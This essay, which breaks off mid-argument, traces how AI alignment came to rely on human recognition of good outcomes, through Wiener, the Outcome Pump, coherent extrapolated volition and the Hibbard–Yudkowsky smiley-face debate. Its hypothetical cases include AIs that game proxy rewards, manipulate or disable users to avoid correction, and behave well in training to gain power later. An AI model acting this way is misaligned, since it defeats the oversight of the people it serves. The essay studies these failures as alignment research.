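# How AI alignment came to rely on recognising good outcomes rather than specifying them

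## What it means to recognise a good outcome without being able to specify it

AI alignment is the study of how to get artificial intelligence systems to do what people want. An early obstacle is that a machine needs its goal in a form it can apply, and people are bad at supplying one. Someone who tries to write down what makes a room tidy or an essay helpful will leave things out, but the same person can judge a particular room or essay quickly and is often right. Alignment researchers have relied increasingly on this ability to judge since 2007, when an essay about an imaginary wish-granting device, the Outcome Pump, drew attention to how much a wish leaves unsaid.

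The phrase "I know it when I see it" covers several different abilities, and two different claims about which of them are easy. It is tempting to argue for one claim and then rely on the other.

### Four things to do with a good flat

Take a student who needs somewhere to live near her university. There are four things she might be able to do.

- Specify a good flat: state in advance, explicitly enough for a letting agent or a program to apply without ringing her up, what counts as one.
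- Demonstrate the choice: work through the listings herself while somebody watches and learns to choose as she does.
- Recognise a good flat: look at a particular one and judge correctly whether it is good or bad.
- Produce one, by whatever means. Luck will do here, which is how producing differs from demonstrating. If a friend happens to have a spare room, the student has a good place to live and an onlooker has learned nothing about how to find another.

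With jokes, people are even more likely to have some of the four abilities without the others. Nearly everyone can recognise a funny joke, far fewer people can write one or perform one well enough for a pupil to copy, and even comedians can't state a rule for what makes jokes funny.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of training a robot to scramble an egg. An engineer would have to define success in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and it isn't clear how. Demonstration sometimes helps, but a person can't easily show a machine with many joints and a very non-human body how to move. For some tasks, then, people can recognise the behaviour they want but can't specify it or easily demonstrate it.

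Viappiani, Faltings and Pu (2011), in *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions*, measured how much students leave out when they try to specify the housing they want. Their web tool, FlatFinder, let students state preferences over ten attributes of real offers, look at some examples, criticise them and search again. The 63 active users whose logs they collected began with little more than two preferences each. After about three rounds, users of a plain version had added 0.64 preferences on average. Another version also displayed flats that would become the best choice if the user cared about something she hadn't mentioned, and its users added 1.46.

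In a supervised study, 40 students used the tool and then read through all 100 flats on offer to say which was really best. Of those who started with the plain version, 45% had already found their best flat using the tool, compared with 72% of those who started with the extra suggestions. The suggested examples therefore brought out wishes that the students had not stated, and those wishes mattered to the choice.

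The study measures the tool against the students' verdicts after reading everything, but it doesn't show that those verdicts were correct. Nobody asked the tenants later whether they were happy. Viappiani and colleagues also hold that people who don't know the market construct their preferences while learning what is available. If that is right, part of the student's rule did not exist before she looked, so even careful questioning beforehand could not have revealed it. It would also mean that whoever picks the examples has some influence over the verdict.

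### Why a searching machine needs a standard

An objective function is a rule that gives every outcome a number, which a machine then tries to maximise. FlatFinder used a simple one, in which each preference had a weight from 1 to 5 and a flat's score was the sum of the weights of the preferences it satisfied. The seven flats below come from a worked example by Viappiani and colleagues. The weights are invented: 3 for a rent under 650 francs, 2 for an unfurnished flat and 4 for a journey of under ten minutes.

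| Rent (francs) | Type | Minutes to university | Furnished | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | room | 17 | yes | 3 |
| 500 | room | 32 | yes | 3 |
| 600 | apartment | 14 | no | 5 |
| 600 | studio | 5 | no | 9 |
| 650 | apartment | 32 | no | 2 |
| 700 | studio | 2 | yes | 4 |
| 800 | apartment | 7 | no | 6 |

The 600-franc studio wins, as it should, because this imaginary student would like it best. If she had mentioned only the rent, four flats would have tied at 3, and the rule would not have favoured the studio over a furnished room 32 minutes away.

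Pressing a flat-hunter for more detail can make things worse. Suppose she wants an unfurnished flat and has to choose between room, studio and apartment on a form. If she has no preference, she may tick "apartment" because apartments are more likely to come unfurnished. Her answer is then a stand-in for what she really wants, and it can push the search towards the wrong flat.

An optimiser is any process that searches many possibilities for the one that scores highest. It needs some kind of score to decide which candidates to keep and which to drop. Google's AlphaEvolve, which Wei describes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* as a clever form of guess-and-check, works on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of a fixed size. The score in that problem is a length, which a computer can measure for every guess.

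A person could instead judge each candidate. This works for seven flats, but Christiano and colleagues point out that it would take far too much human time for systems that learn by trial and error over hundreds or thousands of hours. For those systems, either a person judges a small sample and something else extends those judgements to the rest, or somebody has to write the rule.

### Two claims about what is easy

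The judging–specifying asymmetry is the claim that judging single cases is easier than stating the rule that covers them all. The checking–producing asymmetry is the claim that checking a proposed answer is easier than finding one, which people in the field also express as "verification is easier than generation". Either claim can be true without the other.

English speakers hear at once that "a red big balloon" is wrong, but few can state the rule for the order of adjectives. Judging the phrase is much easier than specifying what makes it wrong. However, checking is no easier than producing in this case, since speakers can say "a big red balloon" as easily as they can approve it when somebody else says it.

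The Clay Mathematics Institute's *P vs NP* gives an example of the reverse case, where a good outcome is easy to specify but hard to find. A university has 400 applicants for 100 dormitory places, and the Dean has listed the pairs of students who must not both get in. A good selection is any 100 students that include no listed pair. Checking a proposed selection is also easy, because it contains only 4,950 pairs to compare with the list. Finding a good one by brute force looks hopeless, since the possible selections outnumber the atoms in the known universe.

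Many everyday cases show both asymmetries, which is probably why people confuse them. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *The P versus NP Problem* describes a shy guest arriving at a big party. If the host says that the guest must know Rose, over by the dessert tray, one glance confirms it. Without the hint, the guest has to walk around the room looking at every face. Checking the host's suggestion is easier than finding a familiar person unaided, and the guest also couldn't write down what makes the face Rose's.

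Neither asymmetry always holds. Wei himself lists exceptions to the claim that checking is easier than producing. These exceptions include adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking the answer often takes as much work as doing the sum. Another is a diet such as "Eat only bison and broccoli", which takes seconds to propose but would take years to test for benefits in a population.

### What a sudoku shows

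Computer science has a precise version of the claim that checking an answer can be easier than producing one. Checking a completed sudoku means confirming that each of the nine rows, columns and boxes contains every digit once and that the printed clues are unchanged. As the grid gets larger, the time needed to check a solution grows slowly, but the time every known method needs to solve hard puzzles grows extremely fast.

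"Slowly" here means no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square. For a problem of size 100, the square is 10,000 steps, while a method whose steps double with each unit of size would need about 10 to the power of 30. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows this slowly. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in time that grows this slowly, however hard the solutions are to find. Everything in P is also in NP. Whether the two classes are the same is a famous open question, but the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that essentially all specialists work on the assumption that they differ.

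A problem belongs to NP only if there is a fast checking program V such that a puzzle x has a solution exactly when some answer y of reasonable length makes V(x, y) return "yes". For sudoku, V is a few lines of code. In the dormitory problem, V checks the chosen students against the Dean's list of incompatible pairs. For human values, we have no such program. Without the Dean's list, the best anyone can do to find students who would live together happily is to name two of them to someone who knows them and see whether she reacts badly. Her judgment then replaces V, and a proof that P and NP differ would not show how reliable that judgment is.

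Aaronson's favourite illustration shows how easily the two claims merge. He wrote in 2011 that if P equalled NP, it would be as if anyone able to appreciate a great symphony could also compose one. He had made the comparison before in a 2006 blog post, *Reasons to believe*, where everyone who could appreciate a symphony would be Mozart and everyone who could follow a step-by-step argument would be Gauss. A reader asked whether solving a puzzle about networks was really as rich as creativity in general. The reply in the comments limited the comparison to work "the fruits of which can be rapidly checked by computer" and conceded that Mozart was a harder case than Gauss. That concession seems right. Each step of a proof can be checked against a written standard, but there is no such standard for a listener's delight, so the symphony example already relies on a judge to stand in for the missing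 rule.

How people can apply a rule they can't state is an old puzzle. In Plato's *Meno* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924), Meno finds that he can't define virtue, though he has made many speeches about it. He asks Socrates how, even if he hit upon the thing, "will you know it is the thing you did not know?" The objection is that someone with no knowledge of the goal couldn't recognise it either. Michael Polanyi described a kind of knowledge that would answer this objection. He called it tacit knowledge, which people have but can't put into words. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), he observed that any description of a friend's face will usually fit millions of strangers, yet we could tell the friend from all of them at a glance. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966), he added that students who learn to identify diseases or rocks from examples come to know something that they, like their teachers,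 can't put into words.

### Questions for any proposal that relies on a judge

When a person's judgement replaces a written rule, the outcome depends heavily on who that person is. The student is a better judge of her own flat than a stranger hired to choose for her. Training also matters. Polanyi mentions that medical students struggle for weeks before they can make out the shapes a radiologist recognises in an X-ray of a lung.

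Recognising a good outcome also depends on what the judge can see. Someone looking for a home can learn the rent and the distance from a listing, but has to visit to notice the damp, and may have to live there for a winter to find out what the neighbours are like. Wei's prime example of easy checking is that any layperson can quickly tell whether a website like Instagram is working properly. A layperson can tell whether the pages load, but can't tell from using the site whether it stores passwords safely. Even a careful and honest judge can be wrong when they can't see a relevant fact.

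How far we can rely on a judge also depends on how hard something is searching for whatever will pass. Suppose our student is a good judge who approves only one in every thousand bad flats she sees. Among the 200 or so offers in the university's database, she will probably never make that mistake. Now suppose somebody can dress up a million bad flats and show her only the thousand or so she would approve. She will be wrong about every flat she sees, even though her judgement is as good as before.

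In *The NP genie*, Aaronson imagined an extreme case: a genie that answers questions only by pointing to evidence that every competent person would find conclusive. In a comment on the post, Noah Stephens-Davidowitz objected that people are bad at checking such evidence. If asked for a plan to stop climate change, the genie would give one that people expect to work, but the plans that sound good to people are not the same as the plans that are good. He thought a hostile genie would be far more likely to produce a dystopia than a utopia.

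## 1960 to 2007: wishes that leave out what the wisher values

The comparison between machines and genies is older than the field of AI alignment. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) retold "The Monkey's Paw", a story by W. W. Jacobs in which a man uses a magic talisman to wish for £200. Soon afterwards, an official from the factory where his son works tells him that the machinery has killed his son and that the company is sending £200 as consolation. The man had wished for the money without ruling out any way of getting it.

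### Correction that comes too late

Wiener rejected a comfortable belief of his day, that a machine puts out only what people put in, so people can always change its course. His counterexample was a program that plays checkers. A simple game-playing machine scores each possible move by adding up weighted factors, such as pieces gained and freedom to move. A learning machine also stops from time to time to review past games and work out which weights best fit the games that were won. After 10 to 20 hours of play, such machines could clearly beat the people who had programmed them.

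People could still criticise what a machine like this did, but the criticism might come too late to be useful, just as a driver may see a wall only when the car is about to hit it. Wiener also mentioned patients with ataxia, who can have healthy muscles and yet fall over because they can't sense their body's position. Similarly, an off switch is little help to someone who doesn't know when to use it. If a bottle factory is run to maximise productivity, unsaleable bottles may bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

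The factory owner would recognise the bad outcome at once if someone showed him the full warehouse, but nobody shows it to him in time. Wiener's best-known warning is therefore about machines that act too fast and too irrevocably for people to interrupt. People who use such a machine had better be sure that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". People who can see what is happening and step in don't need to state their purpose as exactly.

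Wiener's most alarming example was a learning machine that decides when to push the button in a nuclear war. It couldn't learn from real wars, because fighting enough of them to teach it would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to learn from a war game, and if the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener had no procedure for checking a purpose in advance, but he urged people to imagine as fully as they could where their new powers might lead.

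### A judge who can only refuse

One way around the problem of timing is to show somebody the result before it happens. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, written for the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) considered using a machine far more intelligent than any human to do this. He set aside how to build such a machine and asked what it should do.

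He didn't want to give the machine a list of principles. Human psychology contains hundreds of drives, he wrote, which one could label U1 to, say, U245. Even if ten commandments somehow transferred the first ten to the machine, it would completely ignore U11 onwards. It might protect people from harm by taking away their liberty.

Yudkowsky preferred to refer the question back to people, but without simply doing what they asked. In his example, a man called Fred asks for box A because he wrongly thinks it contains a diamond, which is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request but wouldn't help him. Coherent extrapolated volition extends this to all of humanity. The machine would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had "grown up farther together", and it would act where those wishes agreed. Yudkowsky called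 the step from a person's brain to their extrapolated wishes "something complicated". Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later summary, reserves the idea for people who are extremely confident that they can align a very advanced AI on complicated targets.

The proposal depended from the start on people recognising good and bad outcomes. When critics imagined that humanity might turn out to want horrible things, Yudkowsky answered that the extrapolation should use the part of them that looked at the outcome and said "Yuck". He also thought he might have values that he wasn't aware of but "would acknowledge if shown".

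Yudkowsky's Last Judge was a more literal use of the same ability. In case the extrapolation worked as designed and still harmed people, the programmers could appoint someone tolerant and broad-minded to peek at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no. The machine couldn't go ahead without a yes. A no would shut it down, but the judge couldn't ask for improvements.

However, anyone who can refuse often enough can steer the outcome by rejecting every future except the one they personally like. Yudkowsky therefore thought the programmers should have perhaps three tries at a proposal. He counted this as 1.6 bits of influence, the base-2 logarithm of 3, or roughly the number of yes-or-no answers needed to pick one option out of three. Sixteen tries would give them four bits, and he thought people should be extremely reluctant to go that far.

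Yudkowsky also had doubts about the judge. If Americans in 1800 had seen the America of 2000, even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage and might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea. He thought something about the far future was guaranteed to horrify people today, however good that future was. A judge's horror is therefore weak evidence that something has gone wrong, and a veto gives people in the past power over the future.

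Yudkowsky gave a sample dilemma for the Last Judge, in which the future's philosophy is that infants should follow their own wishes, even if they never grow into anything we would call human. The judge sees the weeping parents, reads the wise justifications and has to decide whether to switch the machine off. Yudkowsky didn't expect to answer ten out of ten such questions correctly. He described a Last Judge as "nontrivial to set up safely" and left open whether his theory would need one.

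Unlike the factory owner, the Last Judge can look in time to reject the outcome. But she sees only a forecast, which presumably comes from the machine whose goal is in doubt. If the forecast leaves something out, she will approve a future without having seen all of it.

### The mother in the burning building

Three years later, Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* described the Outcome Pump, a wish-granting device with no mind. The essay divided genies into those that can safely be given the wish "do what I should wish for", those for which no wish is safe, and those that aren't very powerful or intelligent. The Outcome Pump belongs to the second group.

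The Outcome Pump contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. If you set it to heads and toss a coin, you will see heads. You can also give each outcome its own chance of a reset. Suppose heads causes a reset 99% of the time and tails 1% of the time. Out of 200 tosses, about 100 land heads and only one of those survives, while 99 of the 100 tails survive, so the odds are now 99 to 1 in favour of tails. In general, the chance that you end up seeing an outcome is proportional to

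ordinary chance × (1 − chance of a reset).

The pump is therefore an optimiser, although it never makes a plan.

In the story, you are in a wheelchair and your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The pump doesn't take instructions in English, but it has 3D scanners and can match patterns. You hold up a photograph of your mother so it can identify her, and you set the chance of a reset to fall as she gets farther from the centre of the building. When you press Enter, the gas main explodes. The blast destroys the building and throws your mother's broken body high into the air, rapidly increasing its distance from where the centre was.

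If you amend the wish to forbid any outcome that scatters the building materials over too large a volume, your mother falls out of a second-storey window and breaks her neck instead. Yudkowsky then imagined a wish in the style of the Open-Source Wish Project, whose members drafted long wishes in legal detail. It defines "mother" and rules out explosions, walls crumbling so that the building no longer has boundaries, and waiting for the fire to burn down so that a rescue worker can take out the body. The wish ends in an ellipsis because there is always something else to forbid.

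"Get my mother out of the building" sounds much safer than it is because, Yudkowsky argued, people don't even consider plans they would find appalling. He compared the wisher to some early biologists who thought only of solutions they would have used themselves, and so expected that selection in favour of small populations would lead animals to restrain their breeding. When experimenters enforced that selection in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism, especially of immature females.

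If he is right, the effort of imagination that Wiener asked for is least likely to bring to mind the outcomes that a person would reject most strongly on sight.

### A million verdicts in advance

You reject the explosion as soon as you see it, and you would reject the fall just as quickly. You forbid the explosion because you foresee that it would kill your mother, and you don't want that. Your brain doesn't contain a prerecorded statement that blowing up a burning building with her inside is a bad idea. If you try to write down every such ban, Yudkowsky observed, the wish turns into "a giant lookup table" of your judgements on every possible path through time.

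A table like that grows quickly. Suppose that only 20 yes-or-no features of a rescue matter, such as whether she is alive, whether she has burns, whether the dog survives and whether a rescuer dies. That gives 1,048,576 possible combinations to judge in advance. At ten seconds each, this would take a year of eight-hour days, and every further feature would double the work. Judging a rescue that has already happened means answering only one question. James Miller, commenting on the essay, said that law students learn something similar in their first year, namely that every clear legal rule gives a bad result in some cases, which is why judges need some discretion.

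The comparison slightly overstates the work of writing rules, though. The single rule "Reject every outcome in which she dies" fills in 524,288 entries, so nobody would go through the table line by line. The comparison also understates the judge's work, because she would have more than one question to answer if the device showed her every candidate it tried instead of a single rescue.

Recognising a good outcome isn't always quick or certain. Yudkowsky asked about a rescue in which a giant purple monster seizes your mother and carries her out of the fire. Most people can say immediately that this is better than letting her burn but worse than sending a fireman. He then asked whether her life would be worth the lives of two murderers, or the loss of every copy of Bach's Little Fugue in G Minor, and whether a frozen head is a person. He was showing how many values can bear on a single rescue,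 but many readers won't know whether a frozen head is a person, and seeing one wouldn't help them decide.

One commenter thought that hard cases like these needn't worry a wisher much. A genie might have to choose between giving him a life of 200 years with a 20% chance of a painful death and one of 201 years with a 21% chance. If it guesses his preference wrongly, he will be only slightly displeased. Turning him into a fungal colony would be far worse, but it is also much easier to predict that he would object. This argument works well for close trade-offs but less well for the frozen head, where the right answer is unclear and a mistake could end a life.

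### What the Regret Button records

The pump has an Emergency Regret Button on its side, and every wish automatically includes a reset chance of nearly 1 for any future in which the user presses it. The button lets users reject an outcome they recognise as bad without specifying what is wrong with it, but only if they are able to press it. In the story, a burning beam falls out of the sky and crushes you when you have barely started to reach for the button. This outcome still scores very well, because your mother is far from the building and nobody has pressed the button.

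Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely futures in which your mother ends up well away from the fire. In 990 of them you are horrified and press the button, in nine you would be horrified but are dead or unable to move, and in one you are delighted. Without the button, your chance of getting the good future is 1 in 1,000. With it, the pump rules out the 990 and your chance rises to 1 in 10, but in every bad future that remains, you can't object. The pump doesn't have to be hostile for this to happen, because it only selects futures in which the button stays unpressed, whether you are content or dead.

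Some commenters suggested requiring a sign of approval instead. One proposed that the pump reset unless the user typed in a lengthy password to show that he was satisfied. Killing him with a falling beam would then no longer prevent a reset. The commenter admitted that the pump might rewire the user's brain so that he hated his mother, but thought this far less likely than a proper rescue. Another commenter wanted to add a random source as a failsafe, to limit how improbable an event the device could bring about. That would still leave some risk of an odd stroke that made the user enter the code, or of somebody demanding it at gunpoint.

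Another suggestion was to wish for any future in which the user says "thanks genie, great job" without coercion. The reply was that defining coercion is itself exhausting. Even a ban on tampering directly with the brain would allow an argument so powerful that it convinced the user he didn't want his mother to live. Requiring approval is still better than relying on the absence of complaint, because fewer accidents can produce apparent approval than silence. But the user's typing and his thanks are only signs that he is satisfied, and a strong enough search can find futures that contain those signs even though he isn't satisfied.

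Another commenter proposed asking the genie to describe its plan before carrying it out. He argued that people are better at asking questions as they go than at writing a list in advance that covers every situation, which is the judging–specifying asymmetry. His method can't be used with the Outcome Pump, which can't be questioned, but it might work with a genie that is ignorant but honest, since it would have no reason to hide that the mother would die. Someone objected that a far more intelligent genie could use methods that the questioner doesn't understand, with subtle effects on the whole of society.

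### How much a safe genie has to share

The lookup table can shrink only as far as its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. A short program can print a million alternating zeros and ones, but printing the results of a million coin tosses almost always takes a program about as long as the results. The table of rescues takes 1,048,576 bits to write out in full, but a single line of code could replace it if all that mattered was whether your mother survived.

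Yudkowsky claimed that human values lie between these extremes. A brain isn't infinitely complicated, so some finite description could reproduce all of a person's judgements. He thought this description would still be long, because people value many things that don't reduce to happiness or reproductive success. He supported the claim with the list of awkward rescues rather than any measurement. The list makes a one-line rule hard to believe in, but it doesn't show how long the true description is.

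In a much later comment, he put the amount of information at somewhere between a hundred bits and a billion, and used 13,333 as a stand-in. (A note he added in 2024 explains that the essay is about this complexity, not about whether an AI could predict human values.) He wrote that the essay doesn't rule out that supplying the information could be as easy as having people answer 13,333 yes-or-no questions. At ten seconds each, that would take 37 hours. Somebody would still have to know which questions to ask and how to infer all the other answers from those, which is the problem researchers face when they teach a machine from examples.

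The essay concludes that no wish smaller than an entire human morality is safe. You can't predict which of your values a path through time will affect, so a genie that lacks any one of them may choose a path that violates it. A genie is safe only if it shares all your standards of judgement, and "with a safe genie, wishing is superfluous". This rules out writing the goal by hand. The Regret Button and the Last Judge would also be insufficient, because the genie has to apply your standards itself, to every path it considers, before you have seen anything.

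One commenter doubted that even this would be safe. Taste used to be a good guide to health, but manufacturers can now search a much larger range of foods and find ones that taste good and do harm. A genie would search a larger range still, and might find futures that people would judge excellent but that lacked valuable things always present before in what people judged good. Someone else asked how those things could be valuable if people didn't value them, even unconsciously. The commenter admitted that the worry might make no sense if value depended only on human judgement, thoroughly applied and well informed. Even so, the food example seems to show that the genie can't rely on sharing people's quick verdicts. It would need a standard closer to what people would think after learning more, which Yudkowsky had tried to describe in 2004.

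### Whether the pump would really blow up the building

Another reader objected that the explosion is too unlikely. The pump keeps resetting until something qualifies, so it favours probable events, and firefighters arrive at burning buildings far more often than nuclear bombs explode there. Each patch to the wish rules out some bad rescues, and at some point the good ones become much more probable than the bad ones that remain. The wisher could then get a good rescue without ruling out every bad one.

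Whether this is right depends on how steeply the pump's formula raises an outcome's chance of surviving a reset as distance increases. Suppose there is ordinarily a 1 in 100 chance that firefighters will arrive and carry your mother 50 metres away, and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance that an explosion will throw her 250 metres. In another example in the essay, a machine spits out money, and $100 is ten times as likely to survive a reset as $10. If the pump treats distance in the same proportional way, the explosion becomes five times likelier relative to the firefighters, but the firefighters are still 2,000 times likelier overall. If every extra 20 metres instead multiplies an outcome's chance of surviving a reset by ten, the explosion becomes ten billion times likelier relative to the firefighters, which makes it a million times likelier overall.

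The story therefore works only if the chance of a reset falls steeply with distance. Yudkowsky said only that it falls, but he intended the pump to reach outcomes that score about as high as possible, and a steep fall would achieve that. He also limited the pump's power by making it break down if the wish was too improbable, which slightly strengthens the objection.

The pump's result also depends on how physically likely each event is, which may have little to do with what a frightened person expects. A fault that made the scanner show your mother as far away might be more likely than either rescue, and a patch about explosions wouldn't exclude it.

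So the objection holds for a weak pump, whose user could reasonably take the chance, but not for one powerful enough to overcome long odds. A commenter called Eric thought that people would never have such a dangerous device, because technology improves through use until its users can control it. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful enough pump could be used to wish for more powerful pumps, and that what had seemed to work while the genie was weaker than its user would stop working once it was stronger. This is a prediction about how quickly such machines would gain power, and the story of the burning building isn't evidence for or against it.

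## 2001 to 2011: teaching a machine from examples that people recognise

If nobody can write out the full table of human judgements, people can instead collect some of them and let a machine work out the rest. In supervised learning, people label examples, such as photographs marked "smile" or "not a smile", and a program adjusts itself until its answers match the labels. If the learning goes well, the program also labels new photographs correctly. The labellers only need to be able to recognise a smile, not define one.

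Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed giving machines their values in this way six years before Yudkowsky's essay on wishes. The two men argued about the proposal for years, mostly on public mailing lists.

### A machine that loves everyone

*Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001) began with Isaac Asimov's laws for his fictional robots, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being. Hibbard thought that such laws were inevitably ambiguous and that applying them took judgement. He worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes".

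He wanted to give machines emotions instead of laws, above all an unconditional love for all humans. Relatively simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their source of reward. A reinforcement learner tries out actions and repeats those that bring reward, so the intelligent machines would learn to do whatever made people look and sound happy. They would also learn to predict people's future happiness, health and wealth, and treat those predictions as rewards.

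The proposal relies on human judgement twice. Trainers recognise which faces are happy, and later everyone else judges the machine's behaviour just by looking pleased or displeased.

Hibbard did warn that a machine that maximised average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people, so he took as his model a mother who values each child and puts her energy where it is most needed. He also thought it very dangerous to give machines any interests of their own. His warnings are mostly about how to combine different people's happiness, and he took for granted that the machine would have learned what happiness is.

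### Mannequins and smiley faces

In May 2003, Yudkowsky objected that a drug could meet such a machine's standard of happiness, and so could "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The machine would appear to work until it had the power to replace people with mannequins.

Hibbard (2003) replied on the same mailing list that a machine that only chased immediate signals would not be intelligent. An intelligent machine would need a model of the world, which would connect human happiness with a loving family, food and shelter, freedom and meaningful work. He wrote that babies start with simple values about warmth and milk, which grow into love for their mothers. Hibbard valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but he was never tempted to replace her with "a doll and a tape recording".

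A man who refuses the tape recording presumably cares about his wife as well as the sound, which weakens this otherwise appealing answer. Hibbard needed to show that a machine rewarded only for the sound would come to care about her too. He thought any truly intelligent machine would. But his evidence came from babies, who may be born with more than a liking for warmth and milk.

The argument resumed in June 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter in which he quoted the 2001 proposal and asked whether the galaxy would end up covered in tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard called this scenario contradictory because it assumed a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to distinguish a smiley face from a human one, which he said even simple neural networks could learn to do.

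In an email of 12 June, Yudkowsky (2006) granted that a superintelligent machine could tell the two apart. Any program that checks whether two pictures have the same pixels could also do this. But the rule the machine has learned determines which of them it groups with the examples labelled "smile", even if it notices that they differ.

### Two rules that fit the same labels

Yudkowsky gave a fuller version of this argument in *Magical Categories* (2008). In the simplified example below, a person has labelled four scenes, and the machine might have learned either of two rules.

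| Scene | Person's label | Rule A: a living person is smiling | Rule B: a face shape has an upturned mouth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A girl laughing at a joke | smile | yes | yes |
| A bridegroom greeting a guest | smile | yes | yes |
| A man frowning at a bill | not a smile | no | no |
| A boat | not a smile | no | no |
| A smiley face the size of a molecule | none | no | yes |

Both rules fit all four labels. Testing the machine on ten thousand more scenes like these wouldn't reveal which rule it had learned.

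This hardly matters if the program only sorts holiday photographs, because it will probably never come across a molecular smiley face. But an optimiser can make such cases itself. Suppose it has a million units of energy, and that making a living person smile takes 1,000 units while building a molecular smiley face takes a thousandth of a unit. Under Rule A, it can produce at most 1,000 smiles. Under Rule B, it can produce a billion by using all its energy to build molecular smiley faces, which nobody thought to label.

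The person could add a label saying that the molecular face is not a smile. This would eliminate Rule B, but not a rule that accepts any face shape larger than a molecule, including a tiny sculpture. Three yes-or-no features give eight kinds of scene and 256 possible rules for sorting them. If the labels cover five of the eight kinds, eight rules still fit all the labels. Each newly labelled kind halves the number of rules left, but each extra feature doubles the number of kinds. A black-and-white picture with 256 pixels on each side has 65,536 features, so somebody would have to label all 2 to the power of 65,536 possible pictures to settle the rule by labels alone.

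A learner must therefore favour some rules over others from the start, for example by preferring simple ones. Researchers call this its inductive bias. The counting argument shows that what a program learns depends on this bias as well as the labels, so its answers on unfamiliar cases may differ from the labeller's. The argument can't show that learning from examples always fails, because it applies equally to recognising cats, which programs do learn to do.

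Yudkowsky thought a mismatch was especially likely for categories such as "good", because people use many values to decide what belongs in them and sometimes have to work out the answer as they go. He gave the example of Terri Schiavo, a patient with severe brain damage whose life support was the subject of a moral dispute. Pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece couldn't teach a machine whether ending her life support was murder. Nobody then was in her condition, so the considerations that matter in her case wouldn't have affected how anyone labelled the pictures.

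Yudkowsky accepted that people recognise good cases, and he expected anyone who saw the molecular face to "know at once" that it wasn't what they wanted. But he denied that a finite set of people's verdicts passes this ability on to a machine. The same difficulty affects reward models trained on human comparisons, and it returns in later work on latent knowledge, where two "reporters" can fit the same labels.

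Even a perfect grasp of smiles might not be enough. A weak machine could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, but Yudkowsky predicted that a powerful one would wire people's faces into permanent smiles. Rule A would allow this, since those people would be alive and smiling. The fault would lie with whoever chose smiles as a stand-in for happiness. A commenter added that a machine that foresaw its later power would have a strong motive to behave well at first, because the few smiles it got from programmers would be trivial compared with the number it could produce later. Its good behaviour during training would then be weak evidence of which rule it had learned.

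### The story about the tanks

Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with a story about the US Army. Researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees without tanks. The network then classified another 100 photographs correctly, but it did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

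Yudkowsky said he had never found an original source and that the story might not be true, and it probably isn't. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions that go back to 1992 and contradict one another. In some, the network detects the weather, and in others it detects the angle of the shadows or differences in how the film was developed. A discussion thread called *machine learning and unintended consequences* traced the story to a 1992 paper that called it a "legend". In *Detecting Tanks*, Jeff Kaufman points out that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus told the story in almost the same words in a book that year, but left out the word "legend".

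The story probably grew out of a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s about what might have gone wrong in some early neural network research. According to *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the researchers had assembled their photographs in a way that avoided the problem.

A popular story about a network that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers trained the network badly on purpose to see whether people would notice.

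Recent reward models provide better evidence. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered the inputs to leading reward models in ways that should have left the ranking of the answers unchanged. Even minor alterations made the models substantially less accurate, and some scored well below chance. The models had evidently learned to rely on features that a human judge would ignore. Training a model to give paraphrases similar scores made it more robust. The altered inputs were still fairly ordinary text, so we can't tell from this experiment what a powerful optimiser would find if it searched inputs much further from ordinary text.

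### Learning from agreement

In an email of 5 June 2006, Hibbard (2006) quoted a newer design he had proposed in 2004, in which two learning processes would run side by side. One would learn to recognise humans and their happiness, and would be rewarded when the people it currently recognised as human agreed with it. The other would learn how to act, and its reward would be human happiness as the first process currently defined it. The machine's definition of happiness could then change as people changed.

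Two days later, Hibbard explicitly rejected the hard-wired version and asked Yudkowsky to attack a stronger one. The machine would now count dead people as maximally unhappy, so that it had no incentive to kill miserable people, and would give unhappiness more weight than happiness.

Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference. While the machine was weak, it couldn't make molecular smiley faces, so it would never do anything that prompted people to correct the mistake. Once it could make them, Yudkowsky wrote, the number of smiley faces would outweigh people's "frantic frowns". Rewarding agreement would give the machine something else to manufacture, such as tiny speakers that play sounds of approval. The typed password suggested for the Outcome Pump had the same weakness. Hibbard's design also looks circular, since only people the machine already counts as human could correct its idea of a human.

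On 15 June, Hibbard made what seems to me his best argument.

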